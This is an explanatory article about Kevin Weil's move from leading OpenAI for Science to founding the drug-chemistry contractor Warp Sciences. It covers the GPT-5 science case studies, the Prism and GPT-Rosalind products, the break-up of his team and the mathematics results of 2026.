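# Kevin Weil's move from leading science at OpenAI to founding Warp Sciences

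## Who Kevin Weil is and what lead optimization involves

Kevin Weil is an American technology executive who led OpenAI for Science, a team OpenAI started in autumn 2025 to help scientists use its models. He left in April 2026 and six months later launched Warp Sciences, a company in South San Francisco that makes and tests drug molecules for other firms. Kumar (2026), in *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery*, quotes the company as saying, "We're not developing drugs of our own." Warp plans to have robots do more and more of the lab work. It is starting with one stage of drug discovery, lead optimization, in which chemists take a promising molecule, make many slightly different versions of it and test each one.

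The main dates:

- 10 June 2024: OpenAI (2024) announced Weil as its chief product officer.
- 16 October 2025: Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025) reported the first recruit to OpenAI for Science, with Weil already in charge.
- 17 April 2026: Weil announced that he was leaving, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) recorded the same day. OpenAI moved his team's work into its other groups.
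- 12 August 2026: Sunil (2026), in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*, relayed press reports that Weil wanted at least $150 million for a new science company, which he had pitched as a way to gather scientific data for AI models.
- 22 October 2026: Warp Sciences launched publicly with $215 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*.

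### A career in products

Weil earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics at Harvard and a master's in physics at Stanford, and gave up a doctorate to work at startups. *Discovery & AI*, a speaker page from Cisco, where he is a board member, lists early jobs in software engineering and data science at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, Microsoft Research, and the smaller firms Tropos Networks and Cooliris.

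At Twitter he rose to senior vice president of product. An OpenAI biography credits him with leading the creation of Twitter's advertising platform and of Fabric, a set of tools for building mobile apps, and with overseeing the video apps Vine and Periscope. He then ran product at Instagram. At Facebook, Instagram's owner, he co-founded the digital currency Libra and headed product for Novi, the digital wallet meant to hold it. Libra's backers wound it up in early 2022 after regulators objected. Next he was president for product and business at Planet Labs, which sells images of the Earth taken by its own satellites. As OpenAI's chief product officer he led the teams that turned frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, into ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

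Some of this experience applies fairly directly to Warp. Fabric and OpenAI's developer interface were both services for people building their own products, and Warp aims to serve drug companies in the same way. Planet Labs is probably the closest precedent because, like Warp, it had to build and run expensive hardware before it had data to sell. Weil has also spent two decades hiring engineers and explaining technical products to potential customers.

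None of Weil's background is in chemistry. *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the founders as former engineering leads from OpenAI and Meta working with medicinal chemists, who design and make molecules to work as drugs. That description slightly overstates Weil's technical role, since his senior posts from Twitter onward were in product until he took over the science team. A product executive can change a button in the morning and see by evening how a million users responded, but chemists wait much longer to learn whether a change to a molecule was a good idea, and sometimes the molecule never gets made. Weil's physics degrees would help him read the data, but they give little guidance on which compound to make next, or on why a reaction that worked on one molecule fails on a very similar one. That knowledge has to come from colleagues, chiefly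 his co-founder Solomon Reisberg, whom Kumar describes as a former medicinal chemistry leader at the drug company Terremoto Biosciences.

### From target to medicine

Most pills contain small molecules, compounds light enough for chemists to make by ordinary synthesis. Antibodies and other protein drugs are far larger, and manufacturers produce them in living cells. Developing a small-molecule drug follows a fairly standard sequence of steps, and imatinib, the leukaemia drug Novartis sells as Gleevec, went through all of them.

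Drug research usually begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity drives a disease. In nearly all patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, for example, two chromosomes have swapped pieces. The swap joins two genes into one that produces BCR-ABL, an enzyme that never switches off and keeps white blood cells multiplying. The enzyme was an unusually clear target because a compound that blocked it ought to stop the cancer cells and leave most other cells unharmed.

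A team next needs a hit, which is any compound with a measurable effect on the target. Teams commonly find hits by screening. They put thousands of stored compounds into tiny wells, each with a little of the target protein, and use an instrument to detect where the protein's activity has changed. Chance plays a large part. Imatinib, for example, began with a hit that chemists at Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss company that later merged into Novartis, found while looking for something to block another enzyme, protein kinase C.

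Many hits turn out to be false positives, or bind to many proteins besides the target. A hit is called a lead when further tests show that it acts on the intended target and chemists can see ways to improve it. Leads still make bad medicines. They may be too weak, or dissolve so poorly that a swallowed dose passes through the body unabsorbed. The liver may break them down within minutes, and they may block healthy proteins as well as the target.

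Lead optimization is the work of removing these faults. The chemists make analogs, which are variants of the lead with a small change in structure, and look for one whose properties are all good enough. This is hard because improving one property can worsen another. For example, adding a greasy group to a molecule often makes it bind more tightly to the target, but just as often makes it harder to dissolve. When one compound passes all the team's tests, the company names it the candidate.

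Researchers then test the candidate in animals, normally a rodent and one other species, to find out which doses cause harm and which organs they damage. High doses of imatinib damaged the livers of dogs, and a finding like that can end a programme at this stage. If the results satisfy the regulator, trials in people follow. Phase 1 trials look mainly at safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in many patients. Doctors gave imatinib to the first patients in 1998, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 2001.

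Warp's work ends before the animal safety studies begin. Better chemistry can produce a better candidate, or the same candidate sooner, but it can't make up for choosing the wrong target.

### One turn of the cycle

Chemists do lead optimization in a loop called the design-make-test-analyze cycle. They propose analogs, synthesize them, measure how they behave and use the results to choose the next ones. A single methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) in imatinib illustrates one turn of the cycle. The example below combines imatinib's chemistry with the division of labour in a typical programme today.

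By this stage the Ciba-Geigy chemists had a lead that blocked ABL, the working part of the leukaemia enzyme. It also blocked protein kinase C, which healthy tissues need. They needed a version that still blocked ABL but not protein kinase C.

A medicinal chemist designs the new molecule, often with a computational chemist and, increasingly, an AI model that suggests structures or predicts their properties. In this example, the chemist takes a minute to draw the lead with a methyl group added to one of its rings, right beside the nitrogen atom that links that ring to the next. The methyl group's bulk forces the two rings to twist relative to each other. The twisted molecule may affect two enzymes very differently if their pockets have different shapes.

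Then a synthetic chemist has to make it, and the position of the methyl group becomes a nuisance. There is no practical way of attaching it to the finished lead. The chemist has to go back to the beginning and start from another bottle, a simple ring compound that already carries the methyl group. The published route then runs through four reactions:

1. Convert a nitrogen group on the starting ring into a guanidine, a cluster of one carbon and three nitrogens.
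2. Use the guanidine to build the second ring, a pyrimidine, with a third ring already attached.
3. Turn a nitro group elsewhere on the starting ring into an amine, which will react with acids.
4. Join the amine to an acid that carries the other end of the molecule.

After each reaction, the chemist usually has to separate the product from solvent, leftover ingredients and by-products, then confirm with instruments that it is the intended compound. Any of the four reactions may give a poor yield or a tar. If the proposed change had been at the other end of the molecule, the chemist could have made one large batch of the amine and repeated only the last reaction, using twenty different acids side by side. So two analogs that look equally simple on a screen can take vastly different amounts of work, and the number of analogs made is a poor measure of a laboratory unless one also knows how hard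 they were to make.

Biologists do most of the testing. They add the new compound to purified ABL at a range of concentrations and find the one that cuts the enzyme's activity by half, then do the same with protein kinase C. The lower that concentration, the stronger the effect. Other specialists measure how well the compound dissolves and how fast liver enzymes break it down. The better compounds are then tested in cells and later in mice or rats. The methyl analog still blocked ABL but no longer affected protein kinase C, which was what the chemists needed.

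The whole team takes part in analysis. Because the new compound differed from the old one by a single group, the team could attribute the change in behaviour to that group, and every later analog kept it. But the compounds still dissolved badly and the body absorbed them poorly, so the next cycle had to address that. The chemists made imatinib by adding a ring with two nitrogen atoms, which mixes well with water. They placed the ring one carbon atom away from the rest of the molecule because joining it directly would have created an aniline, a type of structure that can damage DNA.

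Lead optimization is messier than it looks in hindsight, once a drug has succeeded. Most analogs are no better than the lead and many are worse, and a team has to make them to find out which. Stanciuc writes that researchers often make hundreds or thousands of versions of a promising molecule. Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026), an investment newsletter, puts the number in the hundreds.

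Making the compounds is usually the slow step. A biologist can test a whole plate of them in one run, and software can generate more structures in an afternoon than a chemist could make in a career, but each compound needs its own synthetic route and purification. Figures for the difference are harder to trust. Nexithon Technologies claims in its newsletter that a medicinal chemist can spend weeks on a handful of analogs while a well-run laboratory can produce hundreds, but it gives no source and compares one person with a whole laboratory over an unstated period. O'Shei, a software developer rather than a chemist, makes the more modest point that discovery rarely stalls for lack of proposed structures. The imatinib route supports this, since adding a methyl group was an easy idea to come up with, but finding out whether it helped took four reactions.

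Testing can also become the bottleneck, mainly near the end, when it moves from enzymes in a well to live animals.

### Wet labs and contract research

Designing compounds and analyzing results takes little more than computers and people who know the field, but making and testing the compounds requires a wet lab, where people or machines handle chemicals and biological material. A wet lab needs fume hoods, solvent stores, purification equipment and a licence to dispose of the waste. A small drug company that doesn't want to build one can hire a contract research organization instead.

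Some of the largest CROs run clinical trials, but Warp is a preclinical CRO, so its work stops before testing in humans. In chemistry, the customer usually sends drawings of the molecules it wants, the CRO's chemists work out how to make them, and the customer gets back a few milligrams of each compound, the test results, or both. The customer owns the molecules. Customers commonly pay for a chemist's time by the year, though some contracts set a price for each compound. Drugmakers have long sent much of this work to Chinese firms, above all WuXi AppTec. Stanciuc writes that they do this because those firms are cheaper and faster.

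Warp's first service is called "lead optimization analog synthesis". According to Nexithon Technologies, a drug company brings a promising molecule, Warp's chemists make and test variations of it, and the company uses the data to choose its candidate. Warp therefore takes over the making step of the cycle and much of the testing, while the customer probably still does most of the design.

Unlike an ordinary CRO, which hands over its results and moves on to the next order, Warp also wants to use experimental data to train AI models that will help run the laboratory. Weil's reason, which he gave to Bloomberg in remarks that Stanciuc quotes, is that frontier models have not yet changed this field as they have changed software engineering and mathematics, because it depends so much more on experiment, and "the models need to see that data." As a contractor, however, Warp will see only part of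 the data. It will know how an analog behaved in its own tests, but it will learn whether the molecule went on to harm a dog's liver or help a patient only if the customer reports back.

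## OpenAI for Science, from its start to Weil's departure

Weil announced OpenAI for Science on 2 September 2025 in a thread on X. Some accounts put the start in October, probably because the first outside scientist joined then. Weil (2025) wrote that he wanted to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform that speeds up discovery. He planned to hire a few academics who were among the best in their fields, good at explaining science, and "completely AI-pilled", or already convinced that AI would transform their work. He was not looking for sceptics, who might have found the models' faults more quickly. The academics would work with a small group of OpenAI's researchers to try to prove that the models were ready to help with fundamental science.

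Weil gave four examples of what OpenAI's models could already do. Two were a proof in optimization and a paper on quantum field theory. The other two were in biology. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, had used a custom model to design better versions of proteins related to stem cells. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, reported that GPT-5 had analyzed nearly 1,300 metabolites from 150 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 100 healthy people in under five minutes, which had taken his own team more than a month. Weil's interest in biology therefore predated his drug-chemistry company by at least a year.

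Weil's new job was a sideways move at best. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Chief Product Officer to Lead Science Discovery Group*, he became vice president of AI for science, and his old product team, including the head of ChatGPT, went to Fidji Simo, who had just arrived as chief executive of applications. Weil had a small team of his own to recruit. He also arranged to work as an AI researcher under Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, and with the group that makes synthetic training data. He publicly thanked Bubeck for agreeing to mentor him.

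Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes at Vanderbilt University and kept his professorship there, was one of the first outside scientists to join. The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery* traces his decision to join to a test of GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that spends longer on each question. The model rediscovered the main result of one of his papers in about half an hour. OpenAI's announcements gave no headcount for the whole team. Reporters later published a figure of roughly ten people, but it covers only the staff of Prism, OpenAI's writing tool.

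"First and foremost, we're an AI research team," Weil said in an interview recorded on 10 March 2026, Accelerate Science Now's *EP 15* (2026). He had been hiring practising mathematicians, physicists and biologists because, he said, he couldn't get the models to do what a physicist on his team could. They worked on improving the models in their own fields. He said he would rather see a hundred outside scientists win Nobel Prizes with OpenAI's technology than win one in-house, though the team might attempt some ambitious projects itself, partly to learn what its users needed.

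Much of the science therefore happened at universities, other companies and government laboratories. Brian Spears, who leads AI work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was a regular collaborator. *OpenAI Forum Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Breakthroughs* (Nicholson, 2025) describes how Spears worked with a model on a simplified simulation of burning fusion fuel, repeatedly fixing it when the numbers became unstable. This produced a promising shape for the boundary between hot and cold fuel, which gave the laboratory a better starting point for its expensive supercomputer runs. When OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of Energy, it reported that Weil had also represented the company at a White House event for the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to apply AI to science.

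### The GPT-5 paper

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 20 November 2025) is the fullest record of what the team thought its models could do. It collects thirteen case studies from researchers who had tried GPT-5 on problems they knew well. Seven of the fourteen authors, including Weil, worked at OpenAI. In some cases GPT-5 rederived recent results, and in others it searched the literature or helped a researcher with part of a problem. Four cases produced new results, all in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nine of the thirteen cases came from those fields, three from physics and one from biology.

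The opening case was also the first example in Weil's September thread. Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Each step moves from a point x to x − η∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the slope at x and η sets the size of the step. Three researchers had asked how large η can be while ensuring that no step lowers the function more than the previous one. In the first version of their paper, they proved that this holds for any η up to 1/L and can fail above 1.75/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change. The range between those two values remained unresolved.

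Bubeck gave that version to GPT-5 Pro and asked for a better result. After 17 minutes it returned a proof for η up to 1.5/L, which he checked and found correct. He thought some experts could have done this in hours and most in a few days. But the researchers had already posted a second version that closed the gap with a proof up to 1.75/L. Weil had presented the case as a 50 per cent improvement to one of Bubeck's papers, but Bubeck hadn't written the paper. Bubeck more fairly said that GPT-5 Pro got about halfway from the first version's result to the second's without seeing the second version.

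Lupsasca's case concerned the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. GPT-5 Pro first replied, wrongly, that the equation had only trivial symmetries. Lupsasca then gave it the same problem in flat space, with no black hole. It solved that version, and after this warm-up it solved the original too. Lupsasca knew the first reply was wrong because he already knew the answer, but someone who didn't might have stopped there.

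The biology case is closest to the work Weil does now. Unutmaz's laboratory had briefly exposed human T cells, a type of immune cell, to 2-DG, a molecule that resembles glucose and blocks cells from using it. Two weeks later the cultures contained many more inflammatory cells called Th17 cells, and the laboratory didn't know why. Unutmaz uploaded a chart of the results to GPT-5 Pro, which produced several explanations after 17 minutes. One that his group had not thought of was that the cells may respond less to a signal that normally holds Th17 cells back, because 2-DG also disrupts the sugar chains that cells attach to their surface proteins.

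GPT-5 Pro also proposed a test using mannose, another sugar, which restores the chains without restoring the cell's use of glucose. If adding mannose removed the effect, the chains were probably responsible. Unutmaz's group had already run this experiment and found that mannose did remove the effect. They had also described the experiment in a preprint, and Unutmaz acknowledges that GPT-5 Pro may have known the result. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), the announcement that Weil wrote, omits this caveat and states that the model "suggested an experiment that proved it". A reader would reasonably assume that the suggestion came before the experiment.

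A second test in the same case is harder to explain by memorization. Unutmaz asked what a short 2-DG treatment would do to T cells engineered to attack lymphoma. GPT-5 Pro predicted that they would kill more cancer cells over three days, which matched results his laboratory had never published. However, this was a single prediction, and the main possible answers were "better", "worse" and "no different". The model also did not shorten the laboratory work, because the experiment was finished before anyone asked it a question.

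Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan contributed what the paper calls "a cautionary tale". They asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested one of them for years. It first produced several faulty arguments and cited an online forum answer that did not exist. When they objected, it produced an elegant proof. They were delighted until they found that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. A fresh query to GPT-5 Pro turned up Alon's paper, which GPT-5 had not mentioned when it gave them the proof.

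Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France, gave the most measured assessment. He had not yet seen a model make a decisive contribution to his research, but GPT-5 had saved him an hour or more on a lemma and had quickly shown him why some of his ideas wouldn't work. He wrote that models were "just beginning to be useful as research collaborators". The Decoder reviewed the paper and reached a similar view, noting that people had set the problem and judged the answer in almost every case.

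OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that it chose the cases as illustrations, not as a systematic sample, so they don't show how often GPT-5 helped or how many researchers tried it without success. They do show that GPT-5 saved experts time on narrow questions whose answers the experts could check. Checking was easiest in mathematics, where it means reading a proof, while in biology it usually means running the experiment.

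### Prism

The team's own product was Prism, an online workspace for writing scientific papers. OpenAI had bought Crixet, a web editor for LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians and physicists use for most of their papers. It added its GPT-5.2 model to the editor and released Prism on 27 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), a researcher could ask the model to revise a passage using the whole manuscript as context, look for related work, or turn a whiteboard equation into LaTeX code. Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account could use Prism for free, with unlimited projects and co-authors. OpenAI planned to add versions for businesses and universities, and to reserve some stronger features for paying subscribers.

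Weil explained the thinking behind it in his March interview. He said he had learned at consumer companies to look for problems that people have every day, because users ignore a product that solves an occasional one. Scientists write and revise constantly, he said, but few companies build good tools for them because scientific software is "not a massive industry".

Both points are reasonable, but they also show Prism's limits. Writing rarely holds up an experimental project. A better editor won't help a chemist whose reaction keeps failing, and many chemists and biologists don't use LaTeX anyway. Prism suited mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who had also supplied most of the cases in the November paper. And if scientific software is a small market, a free scientific editor is easy to cut when a company decides to narrow its focus.

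### GPT-Rosalind

On 16 April 2026, the day before Weil left, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model much closer to drug discovery. OpenAI named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained to work with chemistry, proteins and genes and to use scientific databases over many steps. The first partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

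In early tests, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, which covers research work such as finding papers and designing laboratory protocols. The largest gain was in planning how to cut and join pieces of DNA. OpenAI also tested the model with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences. The model had to predict how a sequence would behave and propose new ones. Its predictions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores from human experts, and its proposed sequences ranked at about the 84th. OpenAI used the best of ten submissions from the model, which favors the model unless the experts also had ten tries.

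OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind much more tightly than it had with Prism, because a model that helps design a therapy might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. At launch, only business customers in the United States could apply. Applicants had to show that they did legitimate research with a public benefit, had rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and would let only approved staff use the model in a secure system. Everyone else got a free plugin for Codex that connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 public databases and tools. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that OpenAI had tuned the model to be sceptical but still told researchers to check its results independently.

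Weil's team very likely contributed to GPT-Rosalind, since he had hired biologists to improve OpenAI's models, but it is hard to establish how much. OpenAI does not mention OpenAI for Science in the announcement, and it directs customers to a "dedicated Life Sciences team". If a separate group was already serving drug companies by April, OpenAI could break up Weil's team without disturbing that business.

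### The break-up

Weil announced his departure on X on 17 April 2026. OpenAI was dispersing his team and closing Prism as a separate product, less than twelve weeks after its public release. Particle.news' *OpenAI Loses Three Senior Leaders as It Consolidates Projects Around Codex* reports that the roughly ten people who worked on Prism moved into the Codex group, under Thibault Sottiaux.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was moving its science research into the groups that develop its models, products and infrastructure, according to a summary of the statement in Quartz (2026). The company's stated reason for the Prism decision was that it wanted a single business and product strategy, according to Developments Today's *A product meant for scientists is being absorbed into a broader platform*, which credits WIRED.

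The explanation for the research is plausible. If the team's main job was to make the models better at physics and biology, its scientists needed to work closely with the people who train the models, and a separate unit can make that harder. But a separate unit also has a head who can argue for its share of computing power and new staff. Once the scientists are spread across several groups, each works for a manager with other priorities.

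In a post, Weil called his time at OpenAI "mind-expanding" and recalled moving from product chief to the research team and then starting OpenAI for Science. The unsigned article *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Departs as Science Division Is Merged* reports that in the same post he said that day was his last and confirmed that other research teams would absorb the group. The press accounts quote no reason from him for leaving and no complaint about the decision.

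Reporters offered their own explanations for Weil's departure. Quartz described it as part of a campaign to shut down side projects and concentrate on core products before a possible stock market listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* also linked it to the restructuring, and described a plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex, the Atlas browser and tools such as Prism in one large app. OpenAI was trying to win back programmers and business customers from Anthropic. Bill Peebles, who had led the video app Sora, announced his exit on the same day as Weil, a month after OpenAI decided to close Sora. The third executive to resign that day, Srinivas Narayanan, said he wanted to look after his parents.

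Sora reportedly cost about $1 million a day in computing, so OpenAI had an obvious financial reason to close it. Nobody has published a comparable figure for OpenAI for Science, but a ten-person team running a LaTeX editor was probably a small expense for a company with $13.1 billion in revenue the year before. A wish for fewer separate products explains the end of Prism better than a need to save money does. It doesn't explain why the research team lost its own leadership, since that team worked mostly on the models. When Peebles left, he argued that research like his needs protection from a company's main product priorities. The same might be true of Weil's team, but Weil didn't say so publicly.

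No public source establishes whether Weil chose to leave. Bloomberg Law reported that he was "stepping down", which could describe either a resignation or a departure that someone else wanted. He may have resigned because OpenAI was breaking up his team, or OpenAI may have broken it up because he was leaving. In the March interview, five weeks earlier, he was still describing projects the team might take on. This suggests that the decision came late, although an executive who was planning to leave would have been unlikely to say so on a podcast. The press reported in August that he was seeking money for a new company, which was long enough afterwards to fit any of these accounts. Other senior people also left OpenAI during the year, including the head of enterprise sales, who went in June, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, who announced his exit in August (Fortune, 2026).

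### OpenAI's science work since April

OpenAI went on developing GPT-Rosalind after Weil had gone. In a later update, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the company combined it with the coding and tool-using abilities of GPT-5.5, its newer general model, and compared the two on tests that included the following:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
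| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry, including lead optimization decisions and synthesis planning | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| LabWorkBench | How changes to a laboratory protocol affect its outcome | 63.2% | 55.8% |

MedChemBench is the most relevant of these tests to Warp. It covers much of the reasoning in the design-make-test-analyze cycle: how a change in structure affects potency or toxicity, which trade-offs between properties to accept, and how to make the compound. OpenAI called GPT-Rosalind's result "industry-leading", but the score was barely above a quarter, and specialization had added only 2.4 points, compared with 7.4 points in advice on laboratory protocols. The MedChemBench result is consistent with Weil's later claim that models need more experimental data before they can change the field, but the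 test may also be very hard, or the models may have struggled to read chemical structures. OpenAI designed the test itself, and a good score on set questions wouldn't show that a model can choose a compound that works.

OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide, including some without a business account, and announced that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk was using it to analyze research data and test hypotheses. It made Rosalind the brand for all its life-science products, including a research workspace called Rosalind Workbench, and started a biodefense program under the same name.

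OpenAI gave up the separate science team and the free writing tool but expanded its work in biology, mainly through a product for drug companies and other approved organizations. Weil's original aim was broader, to speed up fundamental science everywhere, and it is harder to tell from outside how much of that work continues. The physicists he recruited may be doing the same research in another group, or they may be helping to develop the next general model.

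GPT-Rosalind left preview on 11 September 2026, and OpenAI set its prices to take effect on 5 October. Seventeen days later, Warp launched, also with a service for drug companies.

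## Weil's forecasts for science and the record in mathematics

While he ran OpenAI for Science, Weil gave a string of talks and interviews about what AI would do for research. He kept returning to three forecasts: that AI would become as normal in science as it had in programming, that decades of progress would fit into a few years, and that robots would run experiments designed by models. The main occasions were:

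- **20 November 2025, OpenAI's podcast.** In OpenAI's *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), Weil described his team's aim as helping scientists do the next 25 years of research in five. He also expected "profound changes" in how people do science within twelve months, in mathematics and theoretical physics and, to a lesser degree, in the laboratory sciences.
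- **January 2026, an interview with MIT Technology Review.** Weil made the comparison that gave The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* its title.
- **29 January 2026, the technology talk show TBPN.** According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil on AI solving open math problems* (2026), a summary of the interview, he put the likelihood of robotic laboratories at 100 per cent and spoke of compressing thirty years of progress into five.
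- **4 March 2026, a public lecture in Los Angeles.** Weil (2026), in *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, repeated the software comparison and called it "very plausible" that scientists would be doing the science of 2050 in 2030.

The software comparison is the easiest to test because it has a deadline. In Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), another January interview, Weil argued that programmers sped up in 2025 partly because the models improved and partly because companies built them into the tools programmers already used, which ended the copying and pasting. He said an engineer who let AI write most of their code was an early adopter at the start of that year, and one who didn't was falling behind by the end. For science, the test is whether most researchers give AI a large share of their main work by the end of 2026, and whether those who don't are falling behind. Weil sometimes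 made a weaker claim, which would be hard to prove wrong, that a scientist who wasn't using AI heavily would be "missing an opportunity".

The figures for compressed progress vary, but all amount to science moving five or six times as fast as before. Checking this would require measuring the old pace in some field, such as the number of famous problems mathematicians solve or new medicines regulators approve in a year, and then seeing whether that pace rose about sixfold and stayed there until 2030. Weil proposed no measure of this kind. On the podcast he presented the figure as a goal, but in later talks he presented it more as a prediction.

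Weil gave his fullest description of robotic laboratories in a talk to start-up founders, which a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery* reports. A model would plan an experiment, perhaps simulate it, and refine the plan. It would then send the plan to a group of robotic laboratories that run day and night, and use their results to design the next experiment. Weil gave no date for this. A single laboratory working this way would fulfil the weakest version of the forecast, but he seems to have meant more than that. On TBPN he imagined the scientist in a lab coat giving way to someone in an ordinary office who manages the ideas while machines do the experiments.

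On TBPN he also said that OpenAI did not plan to build robotic laboratories and would work with existing ones. He told the founders that there had never been more "fertile ground for startups", and that OpenAI was not going to have all the ideas. Executives often flatter audiences of founders, so these remarks may not mean that he was already thinking of leaving.

Two of these conversations came out after he left OpenAI, but they are little evidence of his views by then. He recorded the Accelerate Science Now interview in March, and it was released on 29 April. On 26 June, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026), apparently a recording of his talk to founders. The written account of that talk still gives his OpenAI title, so he probably gave it before 17 April.

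### His reasons and his caveats

Weil's main evidence was how quickly the models' test scores had risen. In the March lecture he cited results on the AMC, an American high-school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, got 9 per cent of the questions right. At the end of that year o1, the company's first model that reasoned before answering, got 74 per cent, and o3 got 89 per cent about five months later. In July 2025 an internal model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He told the founders that models generally go from failing at a task to succeeding 5 or 10 per cent of the time, and then reach 60 or 80 per cent six to twelve months later.

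All of these tests have answer keys, unlike most questions in a chemistry laboratory. An answer key makes a test easy to mark and the skills it measures easier to train.

Weil was fairly candid about the models' limits. On the November podcast he spoke of "small breakthroughs" and said that models working at the limit of their ability were still often wrong. When asked in January about groundbreaking discoveries, he said, "I don't think models are there yet." He added that speeding up science didn't require an Einstein-level rethinking of a whole field. OpenAI was also trying to make its models express less confidence, so that they would offer scientists ideas to consider rather than definitive answers.

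In the lecture he listed three weaknesses. People had trouble telling a correct new proof from an almost correct one. The models favoured conventional approaches, which experts had usually already tried on famous problems. And no model had solved a problem on the scale of the Millennium Problems, seven questions that each carried a prize of $1 million, let alone invented a new field. He thought a Millennium-scale solution might come soon. A few days later he added that getting good research out of a model still took an expert who knew what to ask and when to object.

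### The Erdős posts

Some of this caution came after an embarrassment. In October 2025, about six weeks after announcing the team, Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others. He said the problems had been open for decades.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open problems, some minor and some very hard. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them at erdosproblems.com and marks each as open or solved. Weil took "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem. Bloom replied that it only meant he didn't know of a paper that solved it, and he called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that contained the solutions.

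Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized. The Decoder also criticized Sébastien Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had actually done. That phrase was literally true, but "previously unsolved" was wrong, as Bloom could have confirmed before anyone posted.

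Weil made two other errors of this kind. In September he credited Bubeck with a paper that other people wrote, and in November his announcement of the GPT-5 case studies left out the possibility that the model had already read about the mannose experiment. All three errors made the model look better than it was. They don't make his forecasts wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer other people's accounts of the results when judging whether the forecasts came true.

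GPT-5's literature search was still useful. Bloom said it was impressive enough without anyone calling it something else. A keyword search can miss a paper on the same question if it uses different vocabulary, is written in another language or belongs to another field. On the November podcast, Weil described a researcher in optimization who was sure someone had already studied his question. Weil said GPT-5 found a doctoral thesis written in German and, as far as he remembered, in economics. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, thought at the time that saving time in this way was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

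### What happened in mathematics in 2026

By January, models were producing real solutions. Tao reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously". He pointed out that many Erdős problems had received little attention, so one could stay open for fifty years without anyone trying hard to solve it. He estimated that AI could solve about one or two per cent of open problems with minimal human help. In the March lecture Weil said that mathematicians using GPT-5.2 had resolved 20 or 30 Erdős problems in a month or two, some by finding old solutions and some with new proofs. He called them "pretty low-hanging fruit".

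A fairer test, called First Proof, came in February. Ten mathematicians set ten questions from their own research, kept the answers secret and challenged AI companies to solve the questions within about a week, with no human guiding the model. OpenAI entered an internal model and at first thought six of its answers were right, but someone found a mistake in one almost immediately. Weil could say only that he believed the other five were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that it is hard to be sure without experts in each subject. Later in the same lecture, Weil called the questions "open research problems", although he had just told the audience that the mathematicians had already solved them.

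Theoretical physics also moved quickly. Andrew Strominger, a physicist at Harvard, suspected that a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, could happen under special conditions where most physicists thought its probability was zero. The formula for it had one term for three particles, eight for five, and became unmanageable at six. While Strominger and two colleagues were flying to San Francisco to work on it with Lupsasca, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a simple formula that covered any number of particles. A stronger internal model then proved it before all the passengers had left the plane. The physicists spent the week checking the proof and writing the paper.

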